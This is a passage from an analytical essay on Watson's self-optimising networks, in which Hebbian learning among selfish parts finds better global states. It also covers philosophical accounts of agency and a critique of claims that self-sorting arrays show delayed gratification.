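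Attractors with wide basins therefore start with an advantage. Each visit to an attractor widens its basin, which makes another visit more likely and shrinks the basins of other attractors. If learning is slow enough for the network to sample many attractors before one dominates, the dominant one is likely to be a good one.

Watson and colleagues cite earlier work linking low energy to wide basins in networks with symmetrical weights. For systems where one part's influence on another differs from the other's influence on it, they only conjecture that the link holds on average. The four-unit network under random updating shows that the link can fail even with symmetrical weights.

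### Reaching states the network has never visited

If wide basins were the whole explanation, the network could learn to prefer the best state only after visiting it. Learning would then help it retain the best solution but not find it. Watson calls an organisation *conservative* if it retains good states the system has already visited, and *innovative* if it also promotes good states the system has never visited.

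The block network provides evidence of innovation. It took an average of 1,010 rounds to first reach a best state without learning, and 76 with learning. An unchanged network would have had about a 7% chance of reaching a best state within 76 rounds, so in most runs the basin must have widened before the first visit. Watson and colleagues found a roughly hundredfold difference in their 2009 experiments, which puts the equivalent chance at around 1%.

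A smaller version of the block network shows how this is possible. Suppose there are five blocks of five units, with the same weights as before, and that the network has only ever come to rest with four blocks agreeing and one against them. Each block is the odd one out equally often. Any two blocks therefore disagree in two cases out of five, when one of them is the odd one out, and agree in the other three. On average, the link between units in different blocks grows by (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 of the full amount, even though the network has never come to rest with all five blocks agreeing.

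Links inside a block start at 1, the maximum weight the experiments allow, so they don't grow. Each unit in the odd block is subject to a pull of 4 from its own block and a pull of 20 × (0.01 + 0.2L) from the twenty units outside. When L exceeds 0.95, the outside pull is stronger and the odd block flips. The network now settles with all five blocks in agreement, which is the best state. It had never visited this state, but the statistics of pairs across its earlier resting states contained the information needed to reach it.

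In memory research, attractors like this are called spurious attractors. They are a nuisance because a network that "remembers" a picture it was never shown has made a mistake, and some researchers have designed methods to remove them. In optimisation, however, they can be new combinations of partial solutions that worked well separately. If one local optimum solves the left half of a problem and another solves the right half, the learned links can favour a state that solves both.

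This kind of generalisation can also go wrong. If there are three blocks instead of five, and in every resting state two agree and the third differs, then any two blocks agree in only one case out of three. Their links therefore shrink by a third of the full amount, and learning moves the network away from the best state. For learning to help, the blocks in the sampled states must agree more often than they would by chance.

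A different network shows how a local bias can spread. In the 2009 experiments, Watson and colleagues arranged units in a ring, with positive links that weakened with distance. At first the network settled into short stretches of units that agreed. These states contained reliable information about close neighbours but almost none about distant ones. Learning strengthened the links between neighbours, so the stretches grew longer and contained information about units further apart. Eventually a single stretch covered the whole ring, which is the best state. What the network learned early changed what it could learn later, which would not have happened if it had collected all its samples before learning from any of them.

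### Why self-interested parts learn in this way

So far, the learning rule has come from outside the system. Natural selection could have produced it in a brain because it benefits the animal, but that can't explain how a group of traders or an ecosystem would come to follow it, since nothing has selected the whole for its ability to learn. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* shows that parts which adjust their relationships for their own benefit will follow Hebb's rule without such selection.

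The argument is short. Suppose that each unit is an agent with the utility

u_i = Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where the sum runs over the other agents. An agent first chooses the behaviour, +1 or −1, that gives it the highest utility. Much more slowly, it can also alter its ties. Changing w_ij by a small amount Δ changes its utility by Δs_i s_j, which is positive only if Δ has the same sign as s_i s_j. If two agents behave alike, each gains from making the tie between them more positive. If they behave differently, each gains from making it more negative. This is the direction of Hebb's rule, and both agents favour it, whatever the tie was like before.

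For example, suppose two business partners with a tie of +0.5 choose opposite behaviours, so each loses 0.5. If one of them weakens the tie to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.4. That partner benefits immediately, so it needs no interest in the group, the future or learning to make the change. The agents also don't need to calculate anything. If ties vary at random and changes spread in proportion to the benefit they bring, as under natural selection, the average change is again proportional to s_i s_j.

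The group's total utility, measured by the original ties, is −2E, with E defined as for the four-unit network, because the total counts each pair twice. The block network and the random network above are therefore also experiments on selfish agents, and in both the group ended up with more utility.

Whether the units are "selfish" depends on how the learned ties are interpreted. At L = 4 in the four-unit network, unit 1 leaves the state ++−− because doing so raises its utility under the learned ties from −0.5 to 0.5. Under the original ties, the same move lowers its utility from 1.5 to −1.5, and its utility recovers to 2.5 only when unit 2 follows. The move is in unit 1's interest at every step if the learned ties bring real benefits, but if they change only how unit 1 perceives its situation, it has made a sacrifice without recognising it.

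A model by Davies and colleagues, which Watson summarises, explicitly takes the second option. Its agents come to prefer whatever they are used to. Each has a fixed true utility and a perception of it that habit gradually distorts. They sometimes act against their true utility, and the group's total utility falls for a while before rising above the level it would otherwise have reached. On average, individuals also end up better off. The result doesn't depend on calling the agents selfish, but the explanation changes. In this version, agents do well in the long run because habit keeps them from always taking the best immediate option.

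Neither version can resolve conflicts like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The only resting state is mutual defection. Learning can widen the basins of good resting states, but mutual cooperation is not a resting state. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that selfish changes of this sort would leave a single two-player dilemma unchanged. The model covers groups that are stuck in one stable arrangement when a better stable one exists. This kind of conflict is common, but most discussions of cooperation are about a different kind.

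### Species, genes and springs

In *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*, Watson, Mills and colleagues group gene networks, ecosystems and societies together as networks that shape their components' behaviour and are gradually reshaped by it. The three differ in what natural selection acts on. Selection can favour a gene network as a whole because the network sits inside an organism, whereas an ecosystem does not reproduce and has no population of rival ecosystems to compete with.

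The ecosystem is therefore the more demanding case. Power and colleagues modelled one in which selection acted only on individuals within each species. According to Watson, the community still became better at finding states that resolved the constraints between its species. Selection favours traits that suit each species to its current neighbours, and those traits affect how strongly it interacts with other species. When migration or environmental change disturbs the community, the evolved interactions remain, much as the learned weights survive a restart.

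The mathematics assumes symmetrical weights, meaning that a tie which benefits one species benefits its partner equally. This is reasonable for mutualists, such as a plant and its pollinator, or for two competitors that both gain by using different food. It fits predators and prey less well, because a predator gains when its prey loses, and such pairs can cycle or behave chaotically instead of coming to rest. Selfish changes push the ties in both directions towards the same sign, which should calm these cycles over time, but the experiments with 100 and 120 units used only symmetrical ties.

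In *Natural Induction*, Buckley and colleagues extend this to parts that are not alive. Their systems are networks of viscoelastic connections, which behave like springs that slowly give way under a lasting load. When the network rests in a strained position, each spring yields a little and keeps some of its new shape, so the network will return to that position more easily, as it would after a Hebbian change. Occasional shocks serve as the restarts, and over many shocks the network comes to rest in positions with exceptionally low energy. Buckley and colleagues call this process *natural induction* and argue that natural selection is therefore not the only source of adaptation without design.

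Whether that conclusion follows depends on what counts as adaptation. A network of springs becomes better at relieving the forces between its parts, which is what Watson measures. It does not become better at staying in existence or copying itself, so biologists who reserve the word for traits that serve survival and reproduction can accept the experiment without calling the result adaptation. For explaining how parts can organise themselves, the label matters less than what the process requires, which is only that the springs give way slowly and are shaken occasionally.

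### Learning when to act

In all these models, learning changes what each part tends to do. In a different model, developed by Tissot and colleagues, learning changes *when* the parts act. As Watson describes it, parts whose behaviour is correlated come to act at the same time, so the system searches through the states of whole groups instead of single parts. On some problems this works much better than changing the weights.

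The block network suggests why. A block that has settled the wrong way cannot change one unit at a time, because the first unit to move faces a pull of 4 from its own block against less than 1 from outside. If all five units move together, the links inside the block remain satisfied, and only the weak links to other blocks determine whether the move is an improvement. Those links can therefore guide the whole group even though they are too weak to move any single unit.

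This success fits poorly with the idea that agency requires delayed gratification. In the four-unit network, units 1 and 2 skip the worse state in between if they flip as a block. If they flip in quick succession, an observer who sampled often enough would record a brief rise in the score as they passed through it. Watson describes the timing model both as moving against short-term gains and as jumping over the poor states in between, and both descriptions can be accurate at different time scales. But if a measure of agency counts the height of the rise, the better problem-solver would rate lower when the observer sampled its behaviour less often.

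### What has to come from outside

Parts can form useful links without a designer only under the right conditions, the most important of which is regular disturbance. A system that settles once and then learns only makes its first resting state more stable. In the experiments, a programmer supplies the disturbance by setting every unit to a random value. Natural shocks are rarely so thorough, but Watson and colleagues argue that smaller ones also work if they lead the system to different attractors. A population spread over several places could sample different attractors at the same time. A colony in constant conditions would have nothing to move it from one attractor to another.

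The speed of learning matters just as much. In the ring network, a learning rate of 0.00003 led to the best state, but at 0.00006 the ring froze with two stretches in disagreement. These were single illustrative runs, so the exact figures mean little, but in general, if learning is too fast, the first few resting states determine the outcome before the network has sampled enough of the others. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* also explains that whether the network ends up in the original best state depends on the initial weights and the learning rate. It distinguishes four regimes of learning, some of which end in failure or without a clear result. A programmer can try several rates and keep the one that works, but in nature something else would have to keep the rate within the useful range, and the models don't explain what would do this.

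The problem must also have the right structure. In the 2009 experiments, Watson and colleagues varied the strength of the links between blocks. With strong links there were no traps, so learning didn't help. With very weak links, units in different blocks agreed only slightly more than half the time, and the network needed so many samples to detect the bias that it was almost as slow as one without learning. Learning helped most at intermediate strengths, where the links were too weak to resolve easily but strong enough to make a real difference to the score.

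The baseline in these experiments is the same network restarted repeatedly without learning. That comparison suits Watson's definition, but it reveals little about how the method compares with software written to solve such problems. Watson and colleagues do not claim that it matches the best methods, and argue that its biological importance does not depend on this. The block network is also an easy problem for anyone who can see all of it, because setting every unit to +1 solves it at once. In later, more varied tests, Weber and colleagues applied the model to satisfiability problems, which require finding true or false values that meet a list of logical conditions, and others showed that it works for units with continuous values.

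If learning continues, the learned weights come to dominate the original ones, and the network reaches the same state from every start. That is ideal for a fixed problem with one best answer, but a living body needs different arrangements of its cells at different times, for example when it heals a wound or fights an infection. The network was useful as a memory because it could respond differently to different situations, and with a single attractor it no longer can. In an organism, learning would have to stop, fade or start afresh before only one attractor remained.

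## Does the resulting behaviour belong to the whole?

After a network reshapes its own links, it reaches new states that no designer chose. Watson argues that such behaviour can belong to the system rather than to its parts or whatever trained it. He starts from the difference between how a system works and why it is organised that way.

### How it works and why it is like that

We can explain how an eye works by taking its organisation for granted and describing what each part does. Explaining why the parts have those roles usually requires history, and biologists often tell that history part by part, saying that each gene spread because it gave its bearers an advantage.

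Watson objects that the advantage depends on the other parts. A gene variant that makes the retina more sensitive to light helps an animal that watches for predators but may harm one that lives underground. Whether the animal lives underground depends partly on its own behaviour. Telling the history of one gene therefore means taking the rest of the organism as given, though the organism's organisation is what needed explaining.

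It is also not enough to say that organisms are built to survive and reproduce. Organisms can do this in many ways, with different parts in different arrangements. And before cells formed bodies, there were no bodies whose function could be to survive.

### A network that learns exclusive-or

Watson illustrates the point with a small neural network that learns the exclusive-or function, whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Unlike the self-optimisation model, this network is given the right answers during training. Two inputs, A and B, feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each unit switches on if the sum of its weighted inputs passes a threshold.

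With A and B as axes, the four training cases are the corners of a square. A single unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden units provide two lines, which are enough to separate them.

They can divide the work in several ways. In one solution, one unit computes "A or B", the other computes "not both", and the output is on when both units are on. In another, one unit computes "A but not B", the other computes "B but not A", and the output is on when either unit is on. With the lines in convenient places, the output is on in these regions:

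band: A + B > 0.5 and A + B < 1.5

corners: A − B > 0.5 or B − A > 0.5

| Input (A, B) | Band | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | off |
| (1, 0) | on | on |
| (0, 1) | on | on |
| (1, 1) | off | off |
| (0.5, 0.5), not a training case | on | off |

Both networks are right on all four training cases. But the corner regions cover one quarter of the square and lie entirely inside the band, which covers three quarters, so the networks disagree on half of the possible inputs.

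A hidden unit can compute eight functions that depend on both inputs, and Watson points out that any of the eight can form part of a correct network. We therefore can't tell which of the eight the first hidden unit computes just from knowing that the network has solved the problem. However, only 16 of the 64 possible pairs of functions work. Once we know what one unit computes, only two options remain for the second unit, and they are negations of each other. Watson calls the function *non-decomposable* because the training cases constrain the two units jointly but not separately.

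Still, if the lines stay in the same places, the sixteen arrangements produce only two behaviours. Eight give the band and eight give the corners. Swapping the two units changes how the network works but not how it responds to new inputs.

### Two units settle their roles together

At the start of training, the weights are usually small and random, and neither hidden unit has a clear role. If one unit drifts towards "A or B", training pushes the other towards "not both". If it drifts towards "B but not A", training pushes the other towards "A but not B". This is *symmetry breaking*, in which a process that initially favours no outcome settles into one of them.

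The units affect each other in this way because they share an error. In one common training rule, which uses units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold, each weight from an input to a hidden unit changes by

Δw = η (y − o) v h(1 − h) x

where η is the learning rate, y is the right answer, o is the network's output, v is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, h is the hidden unit's activity and x is the input. The output o depends on both hidden units, so what one unit learns at each step depends on what the other is doing.

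Watson concludes that the network's behaviour depends on "the history of the system, the whole system, and nothing but the system".

### What is left open in a deterministic learner?

"Nothing but the system" is too strong, because training twice with the same starting weights, the same cases in the same order and the same rule produces the same network. These together fully determine the result. Watson says that neither the parts, nor the initial construction, nor the training environment explains what the network computes, which is true of each separately but not of all three combined.

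He also says that the process depends sensitively on initial conditions, and that initial differences between the weights account for very little of the final differences. These claims can both be true if "very little" means that the initial differences are small compared with the final ones. A tilt too small to see can still determine which way a pencil balanced on its point falls.

A more modest claim still holds, which is that explaining the result may require facts about both hidden units. The training cases alone do not determine whether the network ends up with the band or the corners, and the cases together with one unit's starting weights may not determine it either. One could check this by training many networks that differ only in the starting weights of the second hidden unit. If the first unit often ends up with a different function, its role depends on both units. If it nearly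 always ends up with the same function, its own starting weights mostly explain its role. Watson describes the process but gives no figures of this kind.

More data can also close the gap. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies midway between the two training cases that are on and also between the two that are off. If the teacher adds it as a fifth case, only the band fits if the right answer is on, and only the corners fit if it is off, wherever the lines run. The more completely the training covers the possible inputs, the less the behaviour depends on the system's own history.

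An engineer who understood the training well enough could also choose starting weights that lead to the band. Training would then proceed exactly as in a network that happened to start with those weights, but the engineer's choice would explain the result. Whether the behaviour belongs to the system therefore depends both on what happens during training and on the source of the difference that decided the outcome.

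Watson thinks this matters because a system that only memorises past cases cannot respond usefully to new ones. A system's training does not contain the answers to new cases, so its organisation has to supply them. He points to models of evolving gene networks, which can produce body forms that selection favoured in the past and also new forms with the same regularities. But in the exclusive-or example, neither answer at (0.5, 0.5) is better, because the task does not define a correct answer there. The example shows how a whole's history can change its behaviour, but not how the whole can come to serve its parts better.

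### Do the parts leave the whole any causal work?

Even if the network's history explains why it has the band, a critic can deny that having the band causes anything, because the individual weights and signals already produce every output. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, quote the philosopher Jaegwon Kim on this problem: "why cannot P displace M as a cause of any putative effect of M?" Here M is a property of the whole, and P is the condition of the parts that gives rise to it.

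Kim's *exclusion argument* can be set out in four steps.

1. The condition of the parts fixes the properties of the whole, so the whole cannot change unless the parts do.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and that cause lies in the parts.
3. An effect that has a sufficient cause does not need another one, apart from rare coincidences such as two bullets hitting a target at once.
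4. The whole therefore does no causal work of its own.

Potter and Mitchell distinguish this from the claim that some smaller piece of the system produces the behaviour on its own. They answer that claim by pointing to how closely the parts of an organism interact. In a bacterium, a chain of molecules links the receptors that detect food to the flagellum that drives the cell, but the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how the chain responds. The chain looks self-contained only when experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant. This is a good reason not to treat the chain as the sole cause of the swimming, although it doesn't show that every part of the cell matters to every movement.

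Potter and Mitchell's answer to Kim has two parts. One draws on quantum physics, in which even a complete description of a system's smallest components gives only probabilities for what happens next. Potter and Mitchell regard this indeterminacy as necessary for higher-level causes but not sufficient. It supports their answer less than it may seem to, because chance among the components is no evidence that the whole controls them. If the whole made some outcomes more likely than physics predicts, the physical probabilities would be wrong.

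The other part is *multiple realisability*, which means that many different arrangements of the parts can produce the same higher-level pattern. A neuron typically fires if enough signals arrive within a short period. Slight changes in their timing do not affect whether it fires, but a change in the overall pattern does. Potter and Mitchell infer that the effect depends on the pattern and not on the details that realise it.

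The same reasoning applies to the exclusive-or network. The output at (0.5, 0.5) stays on if the lower edge of the band moves from A + B = 0.5 to A + B = 0.6, but switches off if the corners replace the band. Saying that the network has the band therefore identifies what the output depends on better than listing the exact weights does. This argument does not need quantum chance, because the network is deterministic.

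Kim could accept all of this and reply that a pattern is just a group of detailed states, one of which causes the effect each time. Multiple realisability shows which description best explains an effect, but not that the whole adds a cause. The pattern may also lie in only one part of the system, as it does for a single neuron. Potter and Mitchell raise a similar worry, that patterns of activity might control what the organism does just as its molecules were supposed to. They answer that the patterns have their effects because of what they mean to the organism, and that evolution and learning gave them this meaning. This answer brings back the question of why the system is organised as it is.

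Watson does not need to refute Kim, because his measure of agency is compatible with a complete account in terms of the parts.

### Direction from a larger field

Another challenge is that the direction of the behaviour may come from outside the system. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that an entity is goal-directed when it is guided by a *field*, a larger structure that surrounds it, such as the light in the sky or a chemical gradient in an embryo. A dung beetle uses polarised light to keep its course as it rolls its ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. A route stored in the brain would be a poor substitute, because one knock could send the beetle permanently in the wrong direction.

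The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that its goal comes from the light, since the same sky could guide a beetle towards the pile. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that knowing the field is not enough to predict whether an entity will be goal-directed in it, because that also depends on the entity's internal mechanisms.

Babcock and McShea argue that agency requires more than goal-directedness. Gravity guides a rock down a well, which makes the rock minimally goal-directed but hardly an agent. An agent contains fields that guide its smaller parts, and it has more agency when more of its guidance is internal. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but the swimmer's own brain states control the movement only in the second case.

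Following Dennett, they say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. In a deterministic world, someone who throws dice determines how they land but does not control it. Agency depends on control, so determinism does not rule agency out. An agent also does not have to be alive. A hurricane has some agency because its large rotating mass of air directs the eye and eye wall inside it.

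This leads to some odd rankings. A bacterium wandering where there is no food gradient has more agency than one climbing towards food, because nothing outside constrains it. A beetle that cannot see the sky likewise has more agency than one escaping with its dung. Babcock and McShea accept both results, and say that organisms do best when they give up some agency to the environment. For Watson, freedom from outside guidance counts only if it helps the parts do better.

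Field theory also fits the exclusive-or network poorly. Each hidden unit's role depends on the other, and neither unit surrounds or contains the other. If the activity of the whole network counted as a field, almost any set of interacting parts would have one.

### Weighing competing goals

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond argues that pursuing a goal does not by itself make behaviour the organism's own. If natural selection has fixed the response to each kind of situation, then selection explains the behaviour, much as a designer explains what a robot lawnmower does. For Desmond, agency begins when an organism's inherited goals conflict and selection has not determined how to resolve the conflict.

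Desmond gives the example of a gazelle that is grazing as a lion approaches. One inherited mechanism favours feeding and another favours flight. If the gazelle runs, we could attribute the behaviour to a part by saying that its flight mechanism switched on, or to the whole animal by saying that it put safety before food. The second explanation is better if the choice depends on how the gazelle's hunger, its strength and the presence of its young nearby combine in that situation. Desmond calls this *deliberation*, but it does not require conscious thought or even a nervous system.

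Desmond treats deliberation as a form of symmetry breaking. The symmetry is between goals at the moment of action, whereas in the exclusive-or network it is between units during training. The process can be deterministic, and he excludes merely random choices. A rock balanced on a ridge also breaks a symmetry when the wind tips it, but he excludes it because the laws of motion have already determined how it responds. One could object that the same laws govern the gazelle's molecules. He replies that the relevant question for an organism is whether selection explains the behaviour, so we attribute agency by choosing the better explanation in each case.

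It is therefore easy to mistake our ignorance of what causes a behaviour for evidence of agency. Peahens respond to at least seven features of a peacock's display, including the number, density and colour of its eyespots. They almost always reject males with too few eyespots, but no single feature guarantees acceptance. In one study, one male mated nine times, and nobody knows why. Perhaps peahens weigh all the features together, as Desmond suggests, but they may instead follow an inherited rule that researchers have not found. Desmond accepts that evidence of such a rule would count against the idea that peahens deliberate.

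Desmond also argues that there may be no algorithm for behaviour under uncertainty, because some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. This does not follow, since those results concern the general problem of finding a good enough plan, and an animal can follow a simple computable rule without solving that problem.

*Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, a critique in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology, argues that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved through natural selection, explain the supposed cases of agency better than agency does. It also finds no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experiments. The critique is a serious problem for Desmond, who needs agency to explain something that selection does not, but less of one for Watson.

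### What an experiment could decide

Experiments on bacteria could test some of these disagreements. *E. coli* sometimes pauses when it receives conflicting chemical signals, and Desmond notes that researchers can now control its surroundings at the scale of micrometres. They could expose genetically identical cells to the same conflict and record which way each one swims. If the number of each type of receptor is enough to predict the direction, a small part of the cell explains it. If the prediction also requires the cell's metabolic state and recent past, that supports Potter and Mitchell's claim about integration.

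Even then, Desmond would need evidence that selection had not produced a general rule for combining all this information. Watson's measure would require different data, on whether the cell's organisation leaves its parts with less conflict than some other organisation would.

Field theory claims that goal-directedness needs an external field, so it predicts that an animal deprived of every outside cue could not repeatedly recover its course after being knocked off it. An animal that did so would be strong evidence against that claim. But no experiment on the shielded beetle can show whether it has gained or lost agency, because the two sides can agree on everything the beetle does and still define agency differently.

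The exclusion argument is even harder to test. Whatever a network or bacterium does, its parts are in some state at the time, and Kim can say that this state caused the behaviour. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to dispute one of his premises.

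## Do simple sorting programs delay gratification?

Watson's account requires delayed gratification, which is easier to test for than causation by the whole because an experimenter can record it as it happens. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) reports delayed gratification in sorting programs, short routines that computer science students learn early for putting numbers in order.

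They chose such simple programs to rule out hidden mechanisms. When a living cell does something surprising, it may have a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet, but all of a sorting program's instructions are known. They were modelling the repair of a tadpole's face. If experimenters scramble the positions of the facial organs, the organs still move to the correct places as the tadpole turns into a frog. In the model, a number represents each organ, and the numbers in increasing order represent the correct face.

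### Numbers that sort themselves

A sorting program normally has a central controller that can see the whole list. Zhang and colleagues adapted three well-known sorting methods by removing the controller and giving each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of a rule.

- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.
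- In insertion sort, a cell swaps only with its left neighbour, and only when all the cells to its left are already in order.
- In selection sort, each cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. The cell swaps with whichever cell is there if that cell is larger. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

They also damaged some of the cells by freezing them. A *movable* frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An *immovable* one stays where it is. The rules don't include checking whether a swap has worked. The arrays had 100 cells, and the averages come from 100 runs.

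Without damage, all three methods sorted the array completely. Zhang and colleagues scored the damaged arrays by *monotonicity error*, the number of cells smaller than their left neighbour. The table gives the average error at the end of a run.

| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
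| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting arrays ended with fewer errors than arrays sorted by centrally controlled versions of the same methods, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-sorting arrays tolerate damage better.

The rules explain much of this pattern. A single movable frozen cell does not hinder bubble sort, because its neighbours can always start the swap. Bubble cells cannot pass an immovable frozen cell, because they swap only with their neighbours. The cells on each side therefore sort separately, which usually leaves one error on either side of the frozen cell. Selection cells can swap across it, so all the other cells end up in order and the frozen cell causes one error.

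The two outcomes differ much more in how many pairs of cells are out of order than in monotonicity error. Suppose the frozen cell is at position 50. The monotonicity error is about two after bubble sort and one after selection sort. But after bubble sort, each half of the array runs separately from small numbers to large ones, so on average about 1,275 of the 4,950 possible pairs of cells are still in the wrong order, roughly half as many as at the start. After selection sort, only about 25 are.

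### Dips in sortedness

To look for delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues tracked the *sortedness* of each array, which is the percentage of cells that are larger than their left neighbour. The first cell always counts as correct. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they compared the rise with the fall:

D = (rise − fall) / fall

A value of 0 means that the array only recovered what it had lost, and a value of 1 means that it gained twice as much as it had lost. (A figure legend in the paper leaves out the subtraction, which would make every value larger by exactly 1.)

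Four cells are enough to produce a dip. In the array 2 4 1 3, the 4 and the 1 are out of order, so they swap, which gives 2 1 4 3. Now two neighbouring pairs are out of order, where before there was only one. Two more swaps sort the array.

| Array | Monotonicity error | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 75% | 1 |
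| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so D = (50 − 25)/25 = 1. Bubble sort and insertion sort can both follow this route.

A dip in sortedness is weak evidence of problem-solving on its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that a random walker also moves away from its destination at times, and may look as if it is delaying gratification. They therefore tested whether the behaviour depended on obstacles, because frozen cells should not affect D if the arrays were only changing at random.

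| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, bubble sort | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| D, insertion sort | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

D rose with the number of frozen cells for bubble sort and insertion sort. Selection sort had the highest values overall but no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first two methods backtrack more when some cells are defective, and that this backtracking is not random.

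The trend is fairly good evidence that frozen cells affect the dips, but most of the effect occurs without them. With no frozen cells, bubble sort already reaches about two thirds of its final value, and insertion sort reaches more than nine tenths.

Simple counting explains the starting value for insertion sort, with no obstacle involved. The algorithm moves one number at a time left through the part of the array that is already in order. In a random array of 100, about 95 numbers have to move, and nearly all of these moves end by removing one error, which gives about 94 rises. Since the array starts with only about 50 errors, there must also be about 45 falls, each adding one error. Pooling all the dips in a run gives D = (94 − 45)/45, or about 1.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues measured.

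A higher D also doesn't imply more backtracking, because D is the net gain per unit of loss and goes up if the losses get smaller. Over a whole run, sortedness rises from about 50% to at most 100%. If we again pool the dips in each run, a D of 0.24 implies total losses of about 50/0.24 = 208 points, and a D of 0.37 implies no more than 135, so the damaged bubble-sort arrays would have backtracked less than the undamaged ones. Averaging D over separate dips would give different totals, but a higher average still wouldn't show more backtracking.

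### Another distance to the goal

The number in the last column of the four-cell table never goes up. It counts the pairs of cells that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. Computer scientists call such a pair an *inversion*, and a list is sorted when it has none.

Swapping two neighbours changes their order relative to each other, but not relative to any other cell. Swapping an out-of-order pair of neighbours therefore removes exactly one inversion. Bubble sort and insertion sort swap only such pairs, so by this measure they never move away from the goal, with or without frozen cells.

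The published swap counts fit this. A random array of 100 cells has 100 × 99/4 = 2,475 inversions on average. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 swaps for bubble sort, 2,483 for insertion sort and 2,476 for a mixture of the two. The programs made about as many swaps as the arrays had inversions, leaving none for going backwards and returning.

Selection cells swap over longer distances, but *Tight Bounds for Distance-Unbiased Sorting* (2026) proves that swapping two numbers at any distance lowers the number of inversions if and only if the larger number was on the left. *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting* (2025) uses a similar result to show that a process that sorts one pair at a time may make no progress at a given step but never leaves the numbers less sorted. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe, a selection cell's target never moves to the right of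 the cell, so each of its swaps moves a smaller number to the left of a larger one. By this measure, none of the three methods delays gratification.

A third measure gives the opposite result for selection sort. It counts the fewest exchanges that would sort the array if any two cells could trade places. A random array of 100 cells needs about 95 exchanges, and each exchange raises or lowers that number by one. Selection sort took an average of 1,096 swaps, so about 500 of them must have moved the array further from the goal by this measure. The same run can therefore show no delayed gratification or hundreds of backward steps, depending on how an observer measures distance.

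Computer scientists have not settled on a single measure either. *Quick(er)sort and optimal adaptivity* (2025) points out that a list can have many inversions and still contain a lot of order. The bubble-sort array with a wall in the middle is an example, since each half is sorted. Someone who wanted to merge two sorted halves would find the monotonicity error more informative than the number of inversions.

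### Romeo and the wall

Zhang and colleagues could reply that every case of delayed gratification depends on how we choose to measure distance. They take the idea of delayed gratification from the psychologist William James, who contrasted magnets with Romeo. A magnet stays pressed against a piece of wood that separates it from another magnet, but Romeo finds a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet. His straight-line distance from her increases at first, but the distance left along the path around the wall shrinks with every step.

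Finding one steadily falling measure is not enough to rule out delayed gratification. Such a measure exists for any system that reliably reaches its goal, since we can always count the steps it has left. The four-unit network, for example, lowered its energy function at every step while its objective score got worse and then better.

But the comparison with Romeo also suggests measuring distance as if there were no obstacles. We call his route a detour because it is longer than the one he would take without the wall. For an array whose cells swap only with their neighbours, the corresponding distance is the fewest swaps that would sort it if no cell were frozen. This equals the number of inversions, because each swap removes at most one. Romeo moves away from his goal by the obstacle-free measure, but a bubble-sort or insertion-sort array never does. Its cells also cannot go around an immovable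 frozen cell the way Romeo goes around the wall.

Selection sort is a better candidate. To illustrate delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues describe a cell with the value 3 that cannot take the third position because a frozen cell is in the way, so it takes the fourth instead. The array 1 2 4 5 6 3 fits their description if the 4 is frozen. The 3 swaps with the 5, giving 1 2 4 3 6 5, and the error rises from 1 to 2. The 5 and the 6 then swap, and the error falls back to 1. If the 4 were not frozen, the array would sort itself without the error ever rising, so here the frozen cell does cause the temporary rise. Even so, the number of inversions falls from 3 to 2 to 1 throughout. Selection sort is also the one method for which the experiments found no clear relation between frozen cells and D.

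Another possible reply is that in a body, neighbours matter more than distant pairs. Zhang and colleagues think of each tissue as expecting certain neighbours, and of remodelling as stopping once it has them. This is a reasonable argument for a local measure, but sortedness is not quite the right one. In the array 1 3 5 2 4 6, five of the six cells count as correct, yet no number is next to one that should be its neighbour. A measure that counted correct neighbours would fit the biology better, but the experiments would have to be rescored to find out whether D still rose with damage.

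Watson bases the standard of success on what the parts tend to do, which supports counting inversions (pairs of cells in the wrong order). Any two bubble-sort cells in the wrong order would swap if they became neighbours, so they are in conflict before they meet. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Friston makes a related suggestion to look first for the energy function that the sorting process minimises. He expects it to be a simple measure of local differences, but the number of inversions, which includes pairs that are far apart, falls with every swap.

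### Why cells of one type gather together

Levin considers another result more surprising. Because each cell runs its own rule, the experimenters could mix cells with different rules in one array, as biologists combine cells from two species in one embryo. The mixed arrays still sorted themselves, and as they did, cells with the same rule tended to gather together, although no cell could detect its neighbours' rules.

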